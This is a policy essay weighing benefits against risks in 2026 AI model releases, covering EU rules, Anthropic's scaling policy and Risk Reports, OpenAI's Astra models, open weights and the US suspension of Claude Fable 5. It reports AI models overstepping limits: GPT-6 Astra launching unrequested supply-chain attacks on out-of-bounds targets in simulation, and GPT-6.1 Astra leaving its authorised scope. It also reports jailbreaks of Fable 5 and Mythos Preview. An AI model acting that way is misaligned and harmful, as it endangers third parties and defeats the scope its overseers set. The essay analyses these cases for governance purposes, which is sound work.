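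If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model, the model's benefits might become relevant again. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so the company could argue in court that the order would harm its users more than the risk justified.

### The argument between a ceiling and a balance

Regulators can apply a ceiling on risk without knowing the total benefits of a general-purpose model, for which nobody has a reliable figure. Developers hold most of the data on how people use their models and gain from a release, so when regulators weigh benefit against risk, developers have both the means and the motive to exaggerate the benefits. A large enough claim of benefit can outweigh any fixed risk. Under a ceiling, such claims don't help a developer's case, and neither does money already spent, as the Supreme Court held about the half-built reactor.

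Fairness to third parties is another reason to leave benefits out of risk limits. Weighing benefits against risks could allow a plant to put a few hundred neighbours in serious danger because millions of distant customers would get slightly cheaper power. The NRC's objectives for people within one mile and ten miles of a plant are meant to prevent that. The same reasoning applies to people who would die in a pandemic or cyberattack that an AI model made possible.

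But refusing a product can also cause deaths. Suppose a regulator uses the limit of 10 deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours and rejects a reactor design that would cause 15. If the region burns coal instead and 100 people die for the same amount of electricity, the refusal has led to 85 more deaths than approval would have. A regulator could see this by asking what people will use instead, without putting any value on electricity. With AI, the answer would often favour caution, because customers who can't have a new model can usually keep using the previous one. It would be different if hospitals needed the new model to fix security flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

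A risk limit also allows products whose benefits don't justify their risks. A useless product whose risk is just below the limit would pass, whereas a drug regulator would reject it. Limiting the risk of each product does not limit the total risk either. If 15 companies, all within their limits, each ran a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and the chances were independent, the combined chance would be about 1.5 per cent a year and 14 per cent over a decade.

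The most serious objection to the EU's version is that the company sets its own limit. A developer that expects to earn billions from a release has a reason to set its risk tiers too high for its next model to reach, or to attach only mild safeguards to them. The benefits, or at least the company's revenue, then influence the limit without being recorded. If the rules required weighing benefits against risks, the company would have to write down the benefits it claimed, and others could dispute them. The NRC may also face pressure to be lenient, but it sets limits for reactors it doesn't own.

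A regulator could take over that task and still use the two-part structure of nuclear law. It would cap the risk that any developer could impose on outsiders, and require further safeguards only where the reduction in risk justified the loss of useful work. Estimating that loss, for example from blocking help with engineering viruses, is much easier than estimating a model's total benefit.

Setting the limit would be harder. A ceiling spares the regulator from measuring benefits, but it still has to measure risk. A developer that cannot argue that its model is valuable can still argue that disaster is unlikely, and in the dispute over bird flu research, two scientists' estimates of such a probability differed by a factor of millions. The NRC decided in 1990 that its own risk estimates were too uncertain for licensing, even though engineers can trace how a pump or valve might fail and had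 already run reactors for decades. AI evaluators have much less knowledge and experience to draw on. That is a good reason for the Code to define its tiers by what a model can do, which a company can test. But a score on simulated break-ins does not give the probability of harm, and the Code leaves it to the company to explain why a model below the limit is safe enough.

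## How AI companies weigh their own releases

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a model justify the risks. Governments can intervene, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 showed, but a company doesn't normally need a regulator's permission to sell a general-purpose model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its rules and some of the reasoning behind its decisions, so outsiders can check at least part of how it weighs benefits against risks.

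### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, the company says it wants to ensure that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs".

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* worked differently. The change log in version 3.4, dated July 2026, describes the 2024 rules as keeping a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under those rules, Anthropic had to upgrade its security and its defences against misuse whenever a model reached certain capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to hold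 the model back, however useful it was. This was a risk ceiling that Anthropic set for itself, as companies also do under the EU's Code of Practice.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one careful company paused while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument depends on the untested assumption that a pause would not persuade competitors or governments to slow down too.

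Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that no users, even those backed by the most capable states, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this recommendation itself. Its plan for such models is a list of projects, including security research and detailed logs of its internal AI development. It also keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. In May 2026 it moved the date for the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for another safety goal.

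### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has retained some commitments to delay. If it has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

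These promises don't cover what looks like the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it isn't bound to. It also admits that it often won't know which case applies, since it would need evidence about other companies' unreleased models and private precautions. The two promises to delay have probably not applied so far. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

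### From risk to release in a Risk Report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its public models and some internal ones, in which it has to explain whether, and why, the benefits justify the risks. It does not write one for each release, but it analyses a new public model separately if it is significantly more capable than those already covered. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the decision and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission.

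In the first report, published in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from each of its main threats as low. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, it argued that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was too limited to give expert teams much help, so the risk was low, "but with substantial uncertainty". It considered extending its filters to cover more biology, but feared that this would slow useful research. It wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test for society. Drug reviewers make the same kind of benefit-risk judgement, but Anthropic didn't estimate how much research wider filters would slow or how much risk they would remove.

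The report also has a section on benefits, where Anthropic writes that staying among the leading developers lets it put extra effort into good uses of AI, work out safety practices that other companies can afford to copy, and give policymakers credible information. The section gives two figures, a discount of 70 to 75 per cent for nonprofits and the more than 10,000 scientists who had used Anthropic's research connectors in the previous 28 days. These figures measure price and use, not what anybody gained. Anthropic concludes that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

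The argument that a release helps keep Anthropic at the frontier would support almost any release, because it applies equally to every new model, even one that is more dangerous or less useful than the last. A drug company could not win approval for a weak medicine by pointing to the good research that its sales pay for. Anthropic does say that its position is not something to preserve regardless of the consequences, and that it may discuss benefits in more detail if the risks rise. When the risk really is low, a rough account of benefit is enough.

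Anthropic cautions that building powerful models may speed up its competitors, who can train on Claude's outputs, learn from its methods and attract investment because of its success. It says it isn't obvious whether this acceleration makes the world safer or more dangerous, and the report leaves the question open. If the direct risks are as low as Anthropic believes, acceleration may be the largest downside of its work.

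By August 2026 Anthropic was less confident. Two of its four risk ratings had become more severe, though neither was worse than "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also estimated part of the weapons threat. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), it gave a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given well-resourced group would try to make a pathogen much worse than COVID-19, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that somebody would then release the pathogen, deliberately or not. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Mowshowitz gives. He thinks even the upper end is too low, given how often governments have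 run weapons programmes and how often pathogens have escaped.

In its August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic adds that a 1 per cent yearly chance of another event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The benefits he lists from the report include support for state safety laws, work on the models' character, and the company's refusal to allow some uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those may be real benefits, but they aren't measured in dollars, so the expected damage can't be subtracted from them. Anthropic again concluded that it passed the test.

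### What outside review adds

Anthropic must get a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't judge the report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report.

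The non-profit METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. On 8 May, about ten weeks after the report, METR (2026) published its original review together with an updated one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. The review may well have improved Anthropic's argument, but it came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, which was on sale throughout. The FDA's reviewers, by contrast, finish before a drug goes on sale.

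### Marginal risk

AI companies can argue from marginal risk, much as the FDA does when it compares a new opioid with the painkillers already on sale. If attackers can already get the same help from a competitor's model, a new release adds little risk, and withholding it protects hardly anyone. Anthropic allows itself to use this argument, but it must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If the risk across the industry is high and the company justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must describe its competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report themselves.

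The objection is that every developer can cite the others. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, and an attacker needs help from only one of them. The table shows the chance that the attacker gets help, assuming that each company's safeguards fail independently.

| Chance of beating one company's safeguards | Chance of beating at least one of five | The same if one company withdraws | That company's marginal risk |
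| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 7 points |
| 50% | 97% | 94% | 3 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

As everyone's safeguards get worse, the total risk rises and each company's marginal risk falls. In the last row, each of the five companies can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would not reduce the risk, although together they cause all of it. Real safeguards also don't fail independently. If a single trick defeats all five models, each company's marginal risk is again zero.

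The risk that a release adds also depends on how many companies have already released. If each company's safeguards fail half the time, the first release adds 50 percentage points of risk, the second adds 25 and the fifth adds only about 3. Later companies can justify their releases by pointing to the risk that already exists, but the leader cannot. Anthropic's stricter promise for when it is clearly ahead therefore makes sense.

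A company that counts only the risk its model adds to what is already available should count benefits the same way, because customers who lose one of five similar models can switch to another. Anthropic does this by listing only the benefits it contributes beyond the rest of the industry, which explains why much of the list concerns the company and it covers so little of what Claude's users gain.

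For a company that can control only its own releases, the marginal figure is a fair estimate of what its choice would change. A regulator who can set rules for all five companies should use the 97 per cent figure. Anthropic largely agrees, saying the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge every relevant developer's safety arguments. Its February claim about new weapons also met the harder test, because Anthropic said the risk would be low even if all developers had similar models and practices.

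### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far more capable than its predecessor. These first users, in a programme called Project Glasswing, were organisations that could use the model to defend software against attack. This was a staged release, in which a company starts with selected users and widens access as evidence or safeguards improve.

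A model that finds security flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. If a criminal and a browser maker got it on the same day, the criminal would need to find only one flaw, while the maker would have to find the important ones, write patches and persuade millions of people to install them. A head start of some months lets the maker do much of this before the criminal begins. Because the patches protect everyone who uses the browser, a small group of early users can produce a large part of the defensive benefit.

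This meant that programmers and researchers who had no interest in hacking went without the model's help in their ordinary work. Defenders outside the programme, such as a hospital running old software whose supplier had not joined, also went without it. On 2 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, which left fewer organisations without the model but gave more people access that they could leak. As an invented example, if each of 150 organisations had a one-in-500 chance of letting an outsider in over a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26 per cent. Mowshowitz reports an actual leak, in which a few contractors found an exploit that gave them unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

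Anthropic made this decision largely outside its formal scheme. Its policy sets no thresholds for cyberattacks, which Mowshowitz finds odd. The August report did list the handling of Mythos Preview among the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier. The fixes that defenders made are a benefit. But keeping the model from attackers avoided a harm that Anthropic had made possible by building it, and this counts as a benefit only in comparison with a less careful company that would have built the same model.

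Anthropic later used the same training to produce two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it still offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. A security practitioner writing on rud.is thinks that equally capable open models are already circulating. If so, the restriction burdens legitimate users considerably and hardly slows attackers. This is his own judgement, which few outsiders can test.

### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

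OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, September 2026). Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

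Anthropic had held back a whole model, while OpenAI held back one group of functions. OpenAI's choice deprives the public of much less, since people can still use Astra for writing, research and ordinary programming. It mainly affects legitimate security workers outside the tester group, because the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. But OpenAI's approach depends on safeguards that must withstand millions of users, some determined and patient, whereas Glasswing depended on a list of approved organisations.

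Neither kind of restriction deals with a model that does harm without being asked. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's systems rely on), although nobody had requested one and the targets were out of bounds. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Vetting users would not help much, since an honest user's request could lead to the same attack. The filters might help, but the test did not measure their effect.

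OpenAI faced a similar problem with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It shelved the planned October release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The public lost only the improvement over the existing Astra, which stayed on sale. The company gave up revenue and perhaps some of its lead, so this is the best evidence among the 2026 releases that a developer will sometimes decide against its own commercial interest.

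### Open weights cannot be recalled

OpenAI could shelve one model and change the filters on another because both run on computers it controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives up that power because anyone can download, alter and share them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional". A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has already published.

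The framework, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, gives the fullest account of benefits in any of these company documents. Open weights let researchers outside the company check its claims and study the model's internal workings. Businesses can build products without training their own models, hospitals can keep patient records on the premises, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt the model to their needs. Countries and firms without the money to train a frontier model get some of the power that would otherwise stay with a few. Open weights also help defenders who want to search for flaws on their own machines, including the kind of organisation that Glasswing left out. Tse and colleagues don't estimate how large any of these benefits are, and they say that the benefits alone don't settle whether a particular model should be open.

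Companies that release model weights also acknowledge the risks. The developer can't see who is using the model or stop them, and malicious users can remove its safeguards through further training. Other users can weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt the model to ordinary tasks. If the developer fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Running and retraining the largest models takes expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from those models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

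An invented example shows the value of being able to withdraw a model. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has an unnoticed dangerous ability, which attackers would use to do $1 billion of harm a month. If the developer can switch the model off after a month, the expected harm is $50 million. If the developer has published the weights and copies remain useful to attackers for three years, the expected harm is $1.8 billion. The benefits of open weights last just as long, and no company can take them away. Since weights can be published later but not recalled, a developer can first serve the model from its own computers for some months, watch what people do with it, and then publish the weights, though this delays those benefits. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models set lower capability thresholds for further action than closed developers do.

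The framework leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That seems too hasty. If a developer had published a model's weights before running the tests, and the model had turned out to behave like GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody could have withdrawn it.

### A company as judge of its own benefits

Mowshowitz, who admires the Risk Reports, responds to the August conclusion with "They would think that," and adds that Anthropic obviously can't be objective about it. Even a company that estimates the risk honestly has a conflict of interest, because its own losses are limited and the world's are not. Suppose a release would bring a company $5 billion and its customers another $20 billion, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $50 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, twice the total benefit, so the release is a bad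 choice for the world. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, an expected loss of $1 billion, so the release leaves it $4 billion ahead on average.

Companies that judge their own releases can also easily change their limits. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In August the company said its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold, though they might well have met the old one. Anthropic says the new wording more closely matches the threat it worries about, which may be true. A drug company that wanted to switch to a better endpoint near the end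 of its trial would still have to persuade the FDA.

Even a candid company can be wrong about its own safeguards. For almost a year, Anthropic ran conversations with about 50,000 contractors without its biological filters because someone had marked the traffic as internal. Mowshowitz puts the total at 133 million exchanges. Anthropic found and disclosed the error, and lowered its assessment of how well it had contained the risk from known types of weapon.

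AI companies have good reasons to run the tests and write the first assessment of their own models, but those reasons don't justify giving them the last word on whether the benefits are large enough. They have the test results and understand the models better than any outsider, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for an official to find out what was wrong with it. Anthropic argues that safety practices become affordable enough for others to copy only when a company has to make them work while competing, and that policymakers listen to it because it builds some of the most capable models. But the companies' engineers have no special knowledge of whether a model's benefits are large enough, and their shareholders have a stake in the answer. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to order an outside review of a Risk Report, but it did not use that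 power for the August report.

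## The US government's decisions on AI releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government intervened in model releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. No statute specified how officials should weigh a model's benefits against its risks. The evidence of what they counted as a benefit is scattered across an executive order, a leaked letter, testimony to Congress and posts on social media.

### Hassett's comparison with drugs

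On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was considering an executive order on new AI models. Under the order, companies would release models that might create vulnerabilities only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*. A month earlier Anthropic had disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. Many in government and industry feared that attackers would use such models before defenders could react.

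Hassett's comparison left out efficacy and the balance of benefit against risk. He mentioned only safety, as did most of the people who proposed an FDA for AI in 2023 and 2024. The process he described is closer to the 1938 drug law, which required evidence of safety alone. He also said that officials were making sure Mythos "doesn't cause any harm" to American businesses or the government. Taken literally, that standard would rule out any model that can find software flaws, because the same ability helps attackers.

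The testing would probably have fallen to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department. Federal News Network reports that CAISI had carried out 40 evaluations by then and that, according to a think tank close to Trump, it had about 30 staff and had received $30 million in funding since 2024. CAISI's director described its work as understanding frontier AI and its implications for national security, which is different from measuring a model's benefits.

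### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony, saying "I didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Several technology executives had reportedly objected. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while the signed version allowed up to 30, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

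In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the officials to choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, since that period ends before the partners get the model.

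The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models the order covers. The decision rests on classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. A model that gave expert help with engineering a biological virus but was poor at hacking would therefore not be covered.

In section 3(c) of the order, Trump stated that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies can't use that section to create a licence, but they keep every power they already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

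The order contains no test of a particular model's benefits. Its opening section describes AI as good for the country in general, citing innovation, national security and "global AI dominance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists similar aims. The most concrete benefit is in section 2, where Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Officials would treat a model's skill at finding flaws both as a reason to hold it back from the public and as a reason to give it early to defenders. They would not have to estimate how many flaws the defenders would fix, or what everyone else would lose by waiting.

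### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like dangerous hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The jailbroken Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June to cut off both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government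 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department used export controls, which require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule about products that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Previously, the department had consistently held that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce cited a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreign nationals, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

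The government may have chosen export controls because they were quick to use. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter needed no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, unlike a decision on a licence application. But these legal powers direct officials to consider who might get hold of a technology and what they might do with it, without requiring them to consider what lawful users would lose.

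#### Reasons and evidence

Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later, in a letter posted by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the action raised "important questions for the broader U.S. AI ecosystem". At the July hearing, reported by S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. The government published no such assessment when it acted.

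Anthropic found in its own tests that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. This is an argument from marginal risk. If it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 protected nobody from the technique in Amazon's report.

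The risk of a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, could have been a better reason for the government's decision than the Amazon researchers' report. The model underneath Fable 5 can do far more than the researchers got out of it, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find such a jailbreak. An official could reasonably have asked how likely that was in the following months. Amazon's narrow finding is only weak evidence on that question, because every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, and testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

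#### What users lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Those users still had Opus 4.8 and the company's other models, so each lost only the advantage of Fable 5 over the next best model. The Glasswing partners lost a tool they were using to defend software. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's legal authority.

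Officials could have compared the economic cost of the suspension with the reduction in the risk of an attack. As an invented example, suppose 20 million people used Fable 5 each day and each gained $1 a day from it over Opus 4.8. Eighteen days without it would cost them $360 million. The suspension would be worth that if it lowered the chance of a $50 billion cyberattack by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If attackers could get the same help from Haiku 4.5, the reduction would be close to zero. If a universal jailbreak were likely within weeks and might lead to such an attack, the suspension could easily be worth the cost. Even without precise figures, officials could see that the decision depended on how likely such a jailbreak was and whether it might lead to such an attack, which neither side's published evidence settles.

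#### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of partners at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. Danger alone would not explain that order, but it makes sense if officials also considered who would use Mythos 5 and for what, since these organisations run and defend critical infrastructure. This approval for defined users with a defined purpose is the closest the episode came to a drug's indication, though officials gave no estimate of what the partners would gain.

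The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and the system passes these to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the fix still affects programmers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Anthropic hasn't said how many more harmless requests the classifier flags, so outsiders cannot weigh this drawback against the protection.

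According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, it is hard to see which assessment justified the suspension, though its researchers may have reached that view only after the suspension.

Lutnick wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and to strengthen America's leadership in AI, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). He used the word "approve" four weeks after Trump disclaimed any licence. The benefit he mentioned, national leadership, applies to every strong American model, so it can't help officials decide which models should go on sale.

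Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion. None of the four criteria covers what users would lose if the developer withdrew the model.

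### The delay of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked the company to limit the model at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had pre-emptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

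OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI gave Fortune (2026) a milder account, saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback. The restriction covered all three versions of the model, including Luna, the cheapest.

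OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) sets out the company's view of the model's benefits and risks without estimating the size of either. OpenAI said that Sol, the strongest version, was below the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI expected "substantial benefit for legitimate defensive work" and objected that government-controlled access keeps the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders.

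OpenAI planned to use the preview to find out whether its safeguards stopped legitimate users from finishing normal work, which would measure part of the benefit. But the company did not disclose who the 20 organisations in the preview were or what they did, so outsiders cannot tell how closely they resemble the people who would use the model later.

After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). When a source described the outcome as a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That was formally true, but a request from the government was hard to refuse, since OpenAI had just seen it force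 a competitor's models off the market. Kessler later told Congress that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if companies did not use the voluntary route.

The public waited 13 days and could use older models in the meantime, so the loss was probably small. A company planning its next release had more reason to worry, because the government had not published a test the model had to pass or a deadline for its decision.

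### Four proposals and what each would require

Members of Congress have proposed four ways to give such decisions a legal basis. The proposals differ mainly in what must happen before a company may release a model.

| Proposal | Condition for release | Could the government refuse? | Where benefit comes in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | The developer takes part in federal testing | Only if the developer doesn't take part | Nowhere in the decision |
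| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | The developer meets duties on disclosure, risk planning and outside review | No approval step among the main duties | Nowhere in those duties |
| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | The developer carries out the NSA's recommendations | Yes, if it acts in time | Only through the time limit |
| National AI Charter Act (framework, October 2026) | The company has a charter, and high-risk systems pass safety tests | Yes | Possibly, when Congress considers a charter |

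Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the earliest of these bills, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold reported in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill does not require a model to pass the tests before release, so a developer could take part, receive an alarming report and still release the model.

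The bill does not contain a benefit test either. Its opening statement mentions that AI presents "opportunities", but the word plays no role in the operative sections. Department staff would collect data on how likely a model is to cause harm, then send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, which could include licensing. The bill is therefore mostly a way of gathering evidence, and the department could also collect evidence of benefit if Congress told it to.

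Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, its main duties would require developers of the largest models to publish information about them, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations. All of these duties concern risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that Obernolte wants rules that protect Americans without undermining innovation, but an auditor would not have to judge whether the rules achieve this.

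The act grew out of a June discussion draft, which Rep. Trahan's office outlines in *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The draft defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". An auditor who checked a developer against such a level would be applying something like the risk ceilings that companies apply to themselves under the EU's Code of Practice. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes the July version as an improvement but calls for further changes.

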